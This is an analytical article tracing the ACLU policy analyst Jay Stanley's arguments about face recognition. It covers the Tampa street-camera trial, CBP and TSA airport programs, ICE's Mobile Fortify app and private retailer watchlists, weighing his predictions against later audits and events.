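# Jay Stanley on face recognition: tracking, racial bias and calls for limits

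## Jay Stanley and his first case against face recognition, 2002 to 2007

Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US organization that defends constitutional rights in courts and legislatures. He works in its Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project and edits Free Future, its blog on emerging technology. The ACLU's list of his writing begins in January 2002 with a report on a police trial of face recognition in Tampa, Florida. Face recognition software compares images of faces to check whether they show the same person. Stanley wrote the report with Barry Steinhardt, then the ACLU's associate director.

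In that report and its successors, Stanley and Steinhardt argued that the software available at the time did not work, a claim that better software could overturn. They also argued that scanning people's faces on public streets would do harm however well the software worked.

### How face recognition works

Face recognition software first measures a face. Stanley and Steinhardt (2002), in *Drawing a Blank*, gave the examples of how far apart the eyes are, how long the nose is and how sharply the jaw is angled. The software turns these measurements into a template, a numerical record of the face, and scores how similar it is to the template of another image. The operator chooses a threshold, and any score above it sets off an alert for a possible match.

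One-to-one matching checks a face against a single photo, such as the one on the person's ID. One-to-many matching searches for a face in a gallery of many people's photos. One-to-many matching is harder because every photo in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. Tampa's police ran one-to-many searches against a watchlist, a set of photos of people they wanted to be alerted to.

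No threshold eliminates all errors. Two photos of one person differ in lighting, angle and expression, and some strangers look alike, so some pairs of photos of the same person score lower than some pairs showing different people. If the operator raises the threshold, the software reports fewer strangers as matches (false positives) but misses more photos of the same person (false negatives). Lowering it has the opposite effect. An error rate of one kind therefore means little without the other. According to *Camera Shy*, a Government Technology article on the Tampa trial, the alarm threshold was a match on 85 percent of the points the software measured. The vendor, Visionics, claimed an error rate below 1 percent under optimal conditions, which a crowded street at night does not offer.

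### The Tampa trial

On June 29, 2001, the Tampa Police Department began scanning faces in Ybor City, a nightlife district. The communication scholar Kelly Gates writes in *The Tampa “Smart CCTV” Experiment* (2010) that Visionics supplied its FaceIt software free for use with 36 existing street cameras. A week later, Detective Bill Todd defended the system in a CNN debate, *Detective, ACLU Rep Debate Practice of Linking Street Cameras to Identifying Computers* (2001). He compared it to an officer who looks at passers-by with photographs in hand, and said the system immediately discarded any face not in the database.

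The ACLU of Florida asked for the records on August 2 under the state's open-records law. It wanted to know how the city had chosen the system, where the cameras were, whose photos were in the database and what instructions the operators had. It wrote again in October and November. On December 4 the police handed over operator logs for July 12 to August 11, their agreement with Visionics, their operating procedure and a training video.

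Operators had logged 14 possible matches, on July 12, 13, 14 and 20, and all were false. Two matched a person on the street with someone of the opposite sex in the database, and in three more the operators saw at once that age, weight or some other feature ruled the match out. They dismissed the other nine with a note such as "not subject." Todd confirmed to the ACLU by telephone that the system had led to no arrests and had not correctly identified anyone on the watchlist.

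That is good evidence of false alarms but much weaker evidence about the software's ability to spot a wanted person, because the cameras checked so few people. Operators had to zoom in on a face by hand before the software could process it. One night in July, a reporter for the *St. Petersburg Times* watched an operator capture 457 faces, or 0.37 percent of the estimated 125,000 people who came to Ybor City on a typical Friday. Crowd estimates varied widely, though. Todd spoke of up to 150,000 people on CNN, while Gates quotes him elsewhere as saying up to 30,000. With 30,000 visitors, the share would be 1.5 percent.

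If ten people on the watchlist had walked through Ybor City on each of fourteen weekend nights, operators picking faces at random, at 0.37 percent coverage, would have captured a wanted person's face about 0.5 times on average over the whole period. Even flawless software would therefore more likely than not have found nobody.

Scanning more visitors would have created a different problem by setting off many more alarms. The same newspaper reported an average of five alarms a night, or roughly one for every hundred faces if 457 was a typical number captured in a night. At that rate, if the police had scanned all 125,000 visitors, the operators would have received more than 1,300 alarms in a night.

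The log sheets are blank after July 20. Stanley and Steinhardt drew two possible explanations from their talks with the police. The department may have raised the threshold to stop the false alarms, which would also have made a genuine match less likely, or the officers may have decided to record only genuine matches, of which there were none. Stanley and Steinhardt added that bored operators may have captured fewer faces. The blank sheets are consistent with all three explanations, so they don't show how many people the police scanned or how many false alarms officers cleared after July 20.

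The logs stop on August 11, about six weeks into a planned year-long trial. Todd said that a redistricting of the police force had required the department to train new officers, and that it planned to resume using the system. Stanley and Steinhardt doubted this, reasoning that a department that had found the system valuable would not have left it idle for months over a redistricting. Their inference is reasonable, but the documents do not prove it, and Gates goes too far when she writes that the documents revealed poor performance to be the precise reason for the halt.

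Visionics spokesperson Frances Zelazny responded in Security Sales & Integration's *ACLU Says Facial Recognition Technology Invasive, Ineffective* (2002) that perhaps no criminal had been in Ybor City while the system was on, and that a human operator had to verify every match. Given the coverage, she could have been right that no criminals were there, but in that case the trial had given the police no evidence that the system worked.

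Later events supported the ACLU's reading. After the report, Visionics upgraded the system to take faces from six video feeds at once, but Gates found it unclear whether the police ever resumed using it seriously. They abandoned it in August 2003. "It didn't work," a police captain told the Los Angeles Times, and another spokesman attributed the decision to the lack of arrests, not privacy concerns.

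### The burden of proof

Stanley and Steinhardt rested their case on the burden of proof rather than on 14 false alarms. They argued that street surveillance with face recognition could do so much social damage that its proponents first had to show it was highly effective against terrorism and other crime. If proponents could not show this, there was no benefit to weigh against the damage and no need to consider the matter further. The ACLU had also asked about effectiveness before harm in October 2001, when it opposed face recognition in airports.

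They supported their claim that the technology fell short with two government studies and the experience of the Immigration and Naturalization Service, which had tried and dropped a system for identifying people in cars at the Mexican border. They also cited the security consultant Richard Smith, who had found that lighting, camera angle and ordinary glasses could defeat FaceIt. Reason's *Face the Facts* reports that in one of the government studies, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), systems failed on 43 percent of pairs of photos of the same person taken a year and a half apart. It also reports that commercial systems failed a third of the time in the other study, which the Defense Department funded. These studies are better evidence about missed matches than the Tampa logs, because the testers knew which photos showed the same person.

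Techdirt's *ACLU Still Says Face Recognition Doesn't Work* (2002) shared the ACLU's doubts about the technology but criticized the organization for basing an earlier verdict on assumptions, and called for tests by a neutral third party.

Stanley and Steinhardt also addressed the argument that face recognition could deter criminals who believed it worked, even if it did not. They replied that the police would have to mislead the public about the system, and that criminals would go elsewhere. Gates notes that the crime rate in Ybor City did not drop significantly during the experiment.

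Stanley's argument that face recognition failed would hold only until the technology worked, but he seems not to have considered this urgent. "Right now," he told Reason (2002), a reliable face recognition package was "science fiction, which is not our line of work."

### Objections that better software would not answer

*Drawing a Blank* nevertheless contains three objections that would apply even if face recognition worked. One is that operators could abuse it. British camera operators had disproportionately watched people of color, and male operators had used the cameras to ogle women. In Michigan, the *Detroit Free Press* had found officers using a police database to stalk women, threaten motorists and track estranged spouses. Stanley and Steinhardt thought face recognition invites such abuse because it works at a distance on people who don't know about it. Their examples came from other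 tools and other places, and they said in a footnote that the ACLU had no evidence of misuse by the Tampa police and was not accusing them of any.

They also expected what critics of surveillance call mission creep, the spread of a system to purposes, places or people beyond those it was introduced for. Their example was the move from a supposed search for terrorists at the Super Bowl in Tampa in January 2001 to a search for petty criminals and runaways on the city's streets. Face recognition did spread in Tampa, from one day in a stadium to an open-ended run of nights on a public street, but the search was never limited to terrorists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Cameras Scanned Crowd at Super Bowl for Criminals* (2001), the police had compared the fans with photos of criminals "of every stripe" from the start.

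The objection with the best local evidence concerned the watchlist. Todd had told CNN's viewers that it held missing children and wanted felons, but the department's written guidelines also allowed officers to add people because of their criminal record, or because contact with them might yield "valuable intelligence." People the police had no grounds to arrest could therefore set off an alarm when they walked past a camera. More accurate software would make this problem worse, because they would then set off the alarm every time. Stanley and Steinhardt said that listing people this way branded them as permanently "under suspicion." They wanted the country to decide on the practice, which the ACLU opposed, after open debate instead of letting police departments adopt it one at a time.

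### The surveillance society

A year later, in *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains*, Stanley and Steinhardt (2003) warned that cameras, commercial databases and new government powers were together turning the United States into a "surveillance society" while the laws that might restrain them grew weaker. They discussed face recognition in only a few paragraphs, as the technology that turns footage into records about named people. Police could store video indefinitely and search it by person. They could also connect the cameras to a planned system for rating airline passengers, so that an alarm would sound when someone with a bad rating appeared in public.

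The report opens by imagining a Black man from the inner city who goes to a co-worker's barbecue in a rich white suburb. That night someone commits a crime elsewhere in the neighborhood. The police review camera footage, identify the barbecue guest by face recognition and question him at home the next day, because he had been in a place where he "didn't belong."

In this story the software correctly identifies the man, and the harm comes from how the police interpret his presence. Howard Simon, director of the ACLU of Florida, had made the same point about Ybor City in a release from the ACLU (2001), predicting that cameras would follow people of color who were "not where they should be." Joseph Atick, chief executive of Visionics, promoted FaceIt as free of the prejudices of human profiling. Even unbiased matching would not have helped the man at the barbecue. Whether the software errs more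 often on Black faces is a separate question, which became central to the debate only later.

In their wider account, Stanley and Steinhardt answered the most common defense of the Tampa cameras, that nobody can expect privacy on a public street. City councilman Bob Buckhorn had said, "This is not your bedroom." They gave the example of a woman who drives to a store, has coffee with a friend and visits a museum. She is in public all day, but only she knows everything she did. An officer on a corner sees only part of her day, while a network of cameras that can recognize her could connect all her stops.

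In *The ACLU on Surveillance*, the lawyer and columnist Julie Hilden (2003) praised the report's overview but criticized nearly everything else. She thought it offered no constructive solutions, only legal changes that had no chance after the attacks of September 11, 2001. She also found it implausible that surveillance could be both "overwhelmingly threatening" and useless for security. She called the report cowardly for largely leaving out Arab and Muslim Americans, the most likely victims.

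The complaint about solutions is partly wrong. Stanley and Steinhardt proposed changing the terms of public debate, passing a comprehensive privacy law and separate laws for particular technologies, and reviving the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches. They also asked for binding rules on when the authorities may use surveillance cameras, how long they may keep the images and with whom they may share them. But they gave no retention period and no legal standard for a search, and they proposed no rule for face recognition itself, not even a moratorium until lawmakers decide whether and how to allow it. Hilden was also right that they suggested no other way of stopping terrorists.

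Hilden's charge of contradiction is weaker. In a note, Stanley and Steinhardt cited a US military trial in 2002 in which the technology had less than a 20 percent chance of identifying a person in its database, at a reasonably low rate of false positives. A system that misses four terrorists in five is a poor security tool, but one that logs the movements of even one passer-by in ten still gives a government a powerful means of surveillance, and people whom the software wrongly names suffer as well. Hilden's example was Mohamed Atta, the suspected leader of the September 11 attackers, whom an airport camera had filmed. She wrote that face recognition might have stopped him if his face had been on file. Steinhardt had already pointed out in 2002 that the authorities lacked good recent photographs of most members of Al Qaeda.

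She had the stronger argument about Arab and Muslim Americans. The report has little on them beyond a passing mention of agents identifying everyone at an Islamic prayer service. The risk she described, a face recognition camera outside a mosque, would have fitted the report's argument well.

### Boston, Virginia Beach and Mainz

More evidence of failure came in September 2003, when the ACLU (2003) published a confidential report on a trial at Logan Airport in Boston, together with news from Tampa and Virginia Beach, Virginia. The release quotes Steinhardt and other staff, not Stanley. An independent security contractor had found the number of false positives at Logan "excessive," and the work so tiring that each workstation needed at least two people. The Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd* reports that two systems in the Logan trial recognized volunteers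 posing as terrorists 153 times and missed them 96 times, a success rate of 61 percent. The testers could count the misses because they knew who had walked past the cameras, which nobody knew in Tampa.

Virginia Beach had made no arrests with its system in a year, but its police defended it as one tool among others. They had also taken more care than Tampa over safeguards. They held public forums, put up signs, gave only three officers the passwords and let independent auditors enter the control room unannounced. These rules meet some of the objections about abuse and secrecy, but they don't make the system more accurate. On accuracy, Steinhardt went further than the evidence by suggesting that face recognition might be as fundamentally flawed as the lie detector.

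Stanley made nearly the same forecast under his own name in a July 2007 post for the ACLU, "Still Not Ready for Prime Time." He reported that German police had given up a trial at the railway station in Mainz, where the system recognized "wanted" people only 30 to 60 percent of the time. He admitted that the false positive rate was unpublished but assumed it was too high. Face recognition, he wrote, "may never be good enough for this kind of application." (He also mistakenly placed the Tampa installation after September 11, when it came more than two months before.) The Bundeskriminalamt, the German federal police office that ran the Mainz test with 200 commuters, concluded more narrowly that the software could pick wanted people out of a crowd, but only in suitable conditions, above all suitable light.

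Engineers can work on that limit, and they were already making progress. In March 2007, NIST reported that the best results of face recognition software had improved by up to ten times since 2002 (Urs, 2007, *NIST Releases Report on Biometrics Advances*). In his post, Stanley credits voice recognition with great improvement, but not face recognition.

Two months later, Stanley and Steinhardt (2007) were less concerned with accuracy than with the linking of surveillance cameras. In *Even Bigger, Even Weaker*, an update of the 2003 report, they set a "Surveillance Society Clock" at six minutes to midnight and noted only briefly that enthusiasm for biometrics, the identification of people by bodily features, had cooled. Separate private cameras had come first, then networks of government cameras, and now governments were starting to tap into the private ones. New York's police planned to link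 thousands of public and private cameras with license plate readers in a "Ring of Steel" downtown, possibly with face recognition added.

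## Federal agencies: from airport gates to street scans

In 2007 Stanley doubted that face recognition would ever be good enough to pick wanted people out of a crowd. Ten years later he was writing about its use by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which was photographing passengers as they boarded international flights at six airports. Unlike people in a crowd, passengers at a gate stand still, face the camera and have already given their names. Congress had told the government to keep a biometric record of foreign visitors' arrivals and departures so that it could tell who had overstayed a visa. CBP is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as are the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people.

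### The gate system

Stanley (2017), in *What's Wrong With Airport Face Recognition?*, described CBP's Traveler Verification Service (TVS) from a DHS privacy document and a briefing by John Wagner, a senior CBP official. Before a flight leaves, CBP obtains the passenger manifest and collects photos of everyone on it from government databases, including passport and visa photos and pictures from earlier border inspections. Software turns the photos into templates, which form a gallery for that flight. At the gate, a camera photographs each passenger, and the software compares the template of the live photo with the gallery. If it finds no match, according to Wagner, a CBP officer would compare a citizen's face with the passport or check a visitor's fingerprints. By 2020, airline staff were making the passport comparison.

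This is one-to-many matching, as in Tampa, but it is much easier because the gallery holds a few hundred people whom CBP expects to see, and each of them poses for the camera.

Even so, Wagner said that tests had found a false negative rate of 4 percent. On a flight of 200, the software would fail to recognize about eight legitimate passengers. If these errors were independent, it would recognize everyone on only about one such flight in 3,500, so someone would have to stand by at nearly every gate. Wagner suggested that airline workers might do it. Stanley replied that those passengers would then go through the same check as before.

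He also complained that Wagner had offered no evidence for the 4 percent figure. Wagner gave no false positive rate either, which would have shown how often the software accepts an impostor.

Stanley would have preferred fingerprints, if CBP had to collect anything. They already worked in Global Entry, a program for frequent travelers, and nobody can fingerprint thousands of people an hour as they walk down a sidewalk. Wagner told him that CBP chose faces because they were easier to use and because of the "optics of us taking fingerprints from people." Stanley thought the public was right to be uneasy about fingerprints but didn't yet realize what a photo could be used for.

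Stanley also expected face recognition to spread from airports to stadiums and high schools, as metal detectors had. He objected that CBP had a record of abuse and poor oversight, and that Congress had asked for biometrics from foreigners, not Americans. He considered the whole system unnecessary because DHS already knew from names and birth dates who was on each plane, and had itself once argued that this was enough. A manifest can't reveal who is flying on someone else's passport. Stanley acknowledged this but asked how common such travelers were and whether catching them was worth billions of dollars.

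Near the end of the post, Stanley conceded that TVS, considered narrowly, intruded less on privacy than a street system. A face recognition camera on the street can give its operator a person's photo and name, along with the time and place. CBP already had all of that for international travelers, since it held their photos and knew their flights. Most of his case therefore rested on what the government would do next.

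### Identity or weapons

In October 2018 the TSA published a plan to extend face recognition from international travelers to members of PreCheck, who pass a background check in return for lighter screening, and eventually to everyone. In *How the TSA's Facial Recognition Plan Will Go Far Beyond the Airport*, Stanley (2018) objected to the plan's reliance on what he called identity-based security, which screens passengers by who they are rather than focusing on keeping weapons off aircraft, whoever is carrying them. He considered this approach a "giant mistake" of the Bush administration.

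Stanley argued that a name does not show whether its owner is dangerous, so an agency that relies on identity has to attach other information to the name. No amount of information settles the matter, so the agency will always want more. After September 11 the government planned to rate every flier using commercial data, and it retreated to watchlist checks only under political pressure. In 2017 Stanley heard a TSA official say that commercial data was "back on the table." Attacks on aircraft are also so rare that nobody can learn from experience which facts about a person predict one. The TSA gets almost no feedback on its judgments about passengers, whereas a credit card company finds out every day whether its fraud checks work.

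The argument is strong against risk scores but weaker against face matching, because someone could oppose scoring passengers and still want face matching for the narrower purpose of catching borrowed IDs. The TSA already checked IDs and compared names with watchlists, and a camera that catches a borrowed ID makes those lists harder to evade.

In late November 2018 the Secret Service, another part of DHS, announced a face recognition test outside the airport. It would scan video from existing cameras at two places on the White House grounds, which also captured people on nearby streets and in parks, to see whether software could pick out staff members who had volunteered. Using volunteers would let the agency count how often the software missed someone, as in the Logan Airport trial. Stanley (2018), in *Secret Service Announces Test of Face Recognition System Around White House*, called protecting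 the president vital and said the test posed no significant threat to privacy. But he thought it "crosses an important line" toward scanning people on public sidewalks whom nobody suspects of anything. The Secret Service might choose its "subjects of interest" partly from social media posts, and he feared for protesters. The agency promised to keep only the images that matched its volunteers and said people who objected to the cameras could avoid the area.

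### Seven predictions

Stanley (2020), in *U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Airport Face Recognition Program*, laid out the path he expected in seven steps:

1. The gate system becomes entrenched.
2. It spreads to TSA checkpoints.
3. It covers more travelers, and in the end all of them.
4. It becomes mandatory.
5. Agencies add watchlist checks.
6. Airlines' own use of face recognition grows alongside it.
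7. Face recognition moves beyond the airport.

He took much of this from the agencies' own plans, so the early steps required little foresight.

The gate system did become entrenched. Alms (2025) reported that CBP had piloted its exit checks at 57 airports. A final rule, DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), took effect that December. It allows the government to photograph every noncitizen entering or leaving the country by air, sea or land, and removes the old limits to pilot programs and particular ports. CBP expects to cover all commercial airports and seaports in both directions within three to five years. In the rule, CBP calls face matching "accurate, unobtrusive, and efficient" and says it will expose overstays and people using other travelers' documents. Delta was already testing face recognition for check-in and bag drop when Stanley wrote, so his prediction about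 airlines had begun to come true.

Face recognition has also spread to TSA checkpoints, where it is used on ordinary domestic travelers. *TSA's face scan is two programs* (van der Velde, 2026) distinguishes Touchless ID, which travelers opt into at 65 airports, from the default checkpoint camera, used at hundreds. In September 2026, *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026) reported new TSA biometric gates.

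Stanley's forecast was only half right on this point, though. In October 2026, the default checkpoint camera was still making a one-to-one comparison between a passenger's face and the photo on the passenger's own ID, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Stanley had expected the TSA to move everyone to one-to-many searches of galleries in the cloud. He had conceded in 2020 that a one-to-one check raises few privacy issues if it is self-contained and stores no data.

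### What the auditors found

It is unclear whether the TSA's system meets Stanley's two conditions. When the agency first tested the cameras on volunteers in Las Vegas, it planned to keep their photos for up to 180 days for analysis. ACLU's *TSA Testing Face Recognition at Security Entrances* asked what would happen to the data after the test. Officials say the photos are deleted after a match. In Nextgov/FCW's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025), they said that the systems do not automatically store data and that TSA officers resolve any matching problems, but that the TSA can change the system to log data for testing.

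The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, looked into this after senators from both parties asked for a review. The inspector general told Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon in January 2025 that an audit had begun (DHS OIG, 2025), and published a report in September 2026. According to *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026), on the critical blog Bureaucracy Times, the auditors found nothing wrong with routine deletion. But the machines' supplier had been able to extract passengers' data, including images of passports and driver's licenses, during repairs and upgrades. The TSA did not know when this happened, kept no log of it and could not confirm that the company had deleted the data. Kimery (2026) reported the same finding in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*. The TSA accepted all three recommendations and had yet to complete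 one of them.

In an Electronic Frontier Foundation post about the audit, Cope and Ladun (2026) quote the inspector general's phrase "significant weakness." The system was not self-contained. Still, the images mentioned in these accounts came from travelers' documents, and a machine that scanned IDs without matching faces could have leaked them just as easily.

The auditors had also sent people through checkpoints undercover to see whether the technology caught fake IDs and persons of interest. That partly answers Stanley's complaint that nobody can test identity-based security. An agency can test whether it identifies people correctly, but not whether someone's identity predicts an attack. DHS classified the details, so the public has learned little from the exercise. The auditors made six recommendations, and the TSA rejected one.

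The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that face recognition had become more accurate in laboratory conditions but that few rigorous studies had tested it in the field. The claim of high accuracy may well be true, and Wagner's 4 percent may be long out of date, but outsiders therefore cannot confirm either at a working checkpoint.

Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in May 2025 that the DHS privacy office had never done a compliance review that the department's rules required. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the staff also found that the TSA had not published a schedule for such reviews.

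### Can travelers still refuse?

Stanley's prediction that the scans would become mandatory has so far not come true for US citizens. He had cited the TSA's body scanners, which the agency called voluntary while they were controversial and later made compulsory. The 2025 rule keeps CBP's face matching optional for citizens. According to Identity Week, they can tell an officer or airline employee that they decline and go through an ordinary passport check instead. In *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, Miller (2026) judged in late November 2026 that travelers could refuse scans at TSA checkpoints "almost certainly without any major repercussions."

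The right to refuse a face scan doesn't help travelers who don't know about it. Stanley cited reports of travelers who were told they couldn't opt out, or who suffered for trying. One widely repeated figure is that officers tell only 1 percent of passengers that they may decline. Van der Velde traced it to an advocacy group's survey, not to DHS as others had claimed. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share could be much higher.

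Noncitizens have no such choice. CBP had already made the photos compulsory for them by 2020, and the new rule extends the requirement to everyone without US nationality at every kind of border crossing.

Retention periods have also diverged for citizens and noncitizens. In 2017 CBP said it would delete citizens' gate photos within 14 days, and Stanley suspected it would soon keep them longer. It now promises to discard them within 12 hours. Identity Week reports that noncitizens' images can stay in a DHS database for up to 75 years.

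There is less evidence on watchlists. CBP said in 2018 that it planned to run some foreign passengers' photos through IDENT, a DHS biometric database that includes suspected terrorists, criminals and immigration violators. Stanley expected these checks to extend to U.S. citizens, and TSA checkpoints to become places where the authorities arrest wanted people. The 2025 rule lists finding criminals and suspected terrorists among the system's benefits, but it allows citizens' photos to be used only to verify identity. The undercover tests for persons of interest do not prove that the TSA searches faces against a watchlist, because an officer who has confirmed a passenger's name can look up the name instead.

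Citizens' protections rest largely on the agencies' own policies, and Congress has not written them into law. In 2023 Merkley proposed banning the TSA from using face recognition, but the proposal died without a vote. A milder bill from 2025, the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, would guarantee a check without biometrics at every checkpoint and limit how long the TSA keeps data. It has supporters in both parties, but in September 2026 it was still in committee. That month Representative Pramila Jayapal and four other Democrats reintroduced a broader bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance (IANS, *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition*, 2026). Kimery notes that an agency could use such a system only with explicit permission from Congress (*US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, 2026).

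### Mobile Fortify

Stanley had expected face recognition to spread from airports to office buildings, museums and stadiums, as bag searches had. In May 2025, immigration agents began carrying it on their phones. The public learned of their app, Mobile Fortify, the next month, when the journalist Joseph Cox reported on it from leaked documents.

In *Face Recognition and the 'Trump Terror'* (November 2025), Stanley called the pairing of face recognition with the administration's deportation drive "a marriage made in hell." An ICE or CBP agent points a phone at someone, and an app compares the face with 200 million government images. If it reports a match, the agent sees the person's name, date of birth and, reportedly, much more. The app's databases include IDENT (which has records on more than 270 million people), photos from TVS, the FBI's main criminal database, and state driver's license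 records. According to a leaked document, ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent," and CBP will keep every photo, including those that match no one and those of US citizens.

The article's most alarming claim comes third-hand, through Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. He said ICE officials had told the committee that a face recognition match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer could ignore a birth certificate. Stanley added "if true" and explained why this would be reckless. The National Institute of Standards and Technology found that even photos from border crossings give the software trouble because of bad light, tilted faces and cheap cameras. Photos taken with a phone on the street are likely to be worse. He also noted that errors are more common for Black people and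 for women. Police departments generally tell their officers to treat a match only as a lead.

Larger searches also call for more caution because they produce more false matches. If the software wrongly matched one pair of strangers in a million, for example, a search of 200 passengers' photos would produce a false positive about once in 5,000 searches. At the same threshold, a search of 200 million images would produce about 200 false positives every time. To get a usable answer, the operator has to set a far stricter threshold and accept more missed matches. CBP also has a manifest listing who should be at the gate, whereas an agent on the street has only the app's result.

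A later incident fits both Stanley's fear and the case against it. In January 2026, agents at the Minneapolis airport surrounded the car of Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a Somali American Uber driver and US citizen, who refused to show his ID. By his account, published in Mother Jones (2026), Mobile Fortify identified him as someone named Ali. The agents scanned him again, could not establish who he was, and left. If he is right, the app produced a false positive that the agents did not treat as definitive, though a crowd was filming them. DHS would not discuss the incident.

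The department told Mother Jones in a general statement that the app is lawful and serves to "support accurate identity and immigration-status verification." It has published no error rate. In January 2026 it listed the app in an inventory of its AI systems and named the Japanese company NEC as the source of the technology. Filings in a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago revealed that agents had used the app over 100,000 times before DHS acknowledged it, and that DHS keeps the biometric data, including citizens' data, for 15 years. At airports, by contrast, CBP promises to delete citizens' photos within 12 hours.

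A 2023 DHS policy forbade agents to act on a face recognition match alone. DHS has since taken the policy off its website and published no replacement, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies. The ACLU's class action, Hussen v. Noem, accuses agents of stopping people without suspicion and scanning their faces because of their apparent race or ethnicity. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey and other Democrats announced a bill against immigration agents' use of face recognition. By June, ICE was planning to give its face recognition to thousands of police officers, according to Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026).

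### Did the airport system spread?

Mobile Fortify's origins give some support to seeing it as the last of Stanley's seven steps. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) describes it as border technology put to a new use, and Stanley lists TVS photos among its sources. The government had less to build because it had already spent eight years matching travelers' faces.

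Stanley was right about where federal face recognition would end up, but mostly wrong about how it would get there. He thought that people would get used to it at the airport and then accept it elsewhere. Nobody asked the public to accept Mobile Fortify, which agents were using before anyone outside the government had heard of it. The app also doesn't depend on the gate cameras. It can identify Americans from passport records, which the government would hold even if TVS had never existed, as Stanley's own concession in 2017 implies. Scrapping the gate program that year would probably have made the app harder to build, but would not have prevented it. A separate decision to reuse the border system's software and data for deportations better explains the app.

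Information can now also flow the other way, from ICE to CBP. In January 2026, an agent in Maine filmed a woman who was observing an ICE operation and told her that DHS had "a nice little database" and now considered her a domestic terrorist. Court records from an ICE observer's lawsuit in that state show how ICE's data on a person can feed into CBP's border screening. Kimery (2026) described the records in October in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*.

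## Private companies: secrecy, consent and shared watchlists

The Fourth Amendment and the Privacy Act restrain the government but not a store or an arena, which can turn away almost anyone. Stanley therefore has less law to appeal to when he writes about companies. He first wrote about whether customers know about face recognition and have agreed to it, and later about what happens to people a company puts on a watchlist.

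### The talks on consent

In 2014, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, held talks in which companies and privacy groups tried to write a voluntary code of conduct for commercial face recognition. The ACLU's contribution, *An Ethical Framework for Facial Recognition*, proposed that a company get "informed, written, and specific consent" before storing anyone's photo or template for matching, and written consent again before selling or sharing the data. The company would also have to tell people when face recognition was running and offer another way to prove their identity. The ACLU added that no voluntary code could fully protect people without legislation. The paper names no individual author, and NTIA's *Agenda* (2014) lists Chris Calabrese, not Stanley, as presenting for the ACLU that May.

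Others wanted much looser rules. According to Biometric Update's *ACLU wants legislation to enforce facial recognition privacy measures*, TechFreedom proposed letting businesses use face recognition on their own property as long as customers knew about it. The vendors' trade association, IBIA (2014), called biometrics a "privacy-enhancing technology" and blamed the loss of privacy on big data.

In June 2015 nine privacy advocates, including Gabriel Rottman of the ACLU, walked out of the NTIA's facial recognition talks. In a joint statement published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), they said that after 16 months industry could not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should have to ask permission, even when people were walking down a public street and a company they had never heard of wanted to identify them by name. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown's Center on Privacy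 & Technology said the advocates had offered a general opt-in rule with exceptions, then a narrower one, and industry had accepted neither. In Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*, the NTIA replied that the process had "made good progress" and that many participants wanted to continue.

The talks continued for another year. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process* records that a group of participants agreed on a set of best practices on June 15, 2016. That same day, Stanley (2016), in *FBI and Industry Failing to Provide Needed Protections For Face Recognition*, dismissed the document as the work of an industry that wanted to avoid firm commitments. The NTIA was right that the talks could produce a text, but the advocates had left because of a disagreement about whether companies would ever have to ask permission.

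### Asking the stores

In February 2018 Stanley and his ACLU colleague Jenna Bitar tried to find out which stores were using face recognition. They took the National Retail Federation's list of the top 20 retailers, dropped Amazon because it had few physical stores, and added Disney because of its theme parks. They asked each company, "Are you using face recognition with cameras on your customers?"

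Bitar and Stanley (2018), in *Are Stores You Shop at Secretly Using Face Recognition on You?*, reported one yes and one no. The hardware chain Lowe's said it used face recognition to identify shoplifters. Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, said it did not use it. Of the other 18, five declined to say and 13 gave no answer at all. (The published table has only 19 names. Since both Lowe's and Ahold Delhaize are in it, the missing company must be one that refused.)

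A company's refusal to answer the ACLU doesn't show that it was scanning faces. Home Depot had told Fortune in 2015 that it did not use face recognition, and Walmart had said that it had tried the technology and stopped, but neither would repeat this to the ACLU. A company that doesn't use face recognition may still want shoplifters to think it might. The survey is therefore good evidence that companies were secretive, but very weak evidence of how many retailers used the technology.

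Stanley and Bitar gave Lowe's some credit for answering and for saying it kept no facial data on people who did not match its list of suspected shoplifters. But software has to measure every face to find the few on a list, so Lowe's was still putting all its customers through what Stanley and Bitar called a "virtual lineup." They wanted Lowe's to post signs in its stores.

### From an argument with a clerk to a ban

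Three weeks after the survey came out, Stanley (2018) wrote about the watchlists themselves in *A Looming Implication of Face Recognition*. Forbes had reported that the company Terrogence was selling a database of faces of supposed terrorists and criminals, collected from online videos and photos. Stanley imagined a market in such lists, with versions for corner shops and for companies that wanted to keep out labor organizers. He said he didn't know how likely this was. The ACLU also lists two posts by him from February 2022, *Three Key Problems with the Government's Use of a Flawed Facial Recognition Service* and *A Scary Demonstration of What Unchecked Face Recognition Could Look Like*.

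In December 2018, Stanley explained how a private watchlist could grow, after Rolling Stone reported that security staff had scanned the crowd for stalkers at a Taylor Swift concert in Los Angeles. The staff had set up a kiosk that played concert highlights, with a camera that captured the faces of people who stopped to watch. In *The Problem With Using Face Recognition on Fans* (Stanley, 2018), he acknowledged that stalkers are a real danger but thought the venue should have told fans about the scans, preferably before they bought tickets.

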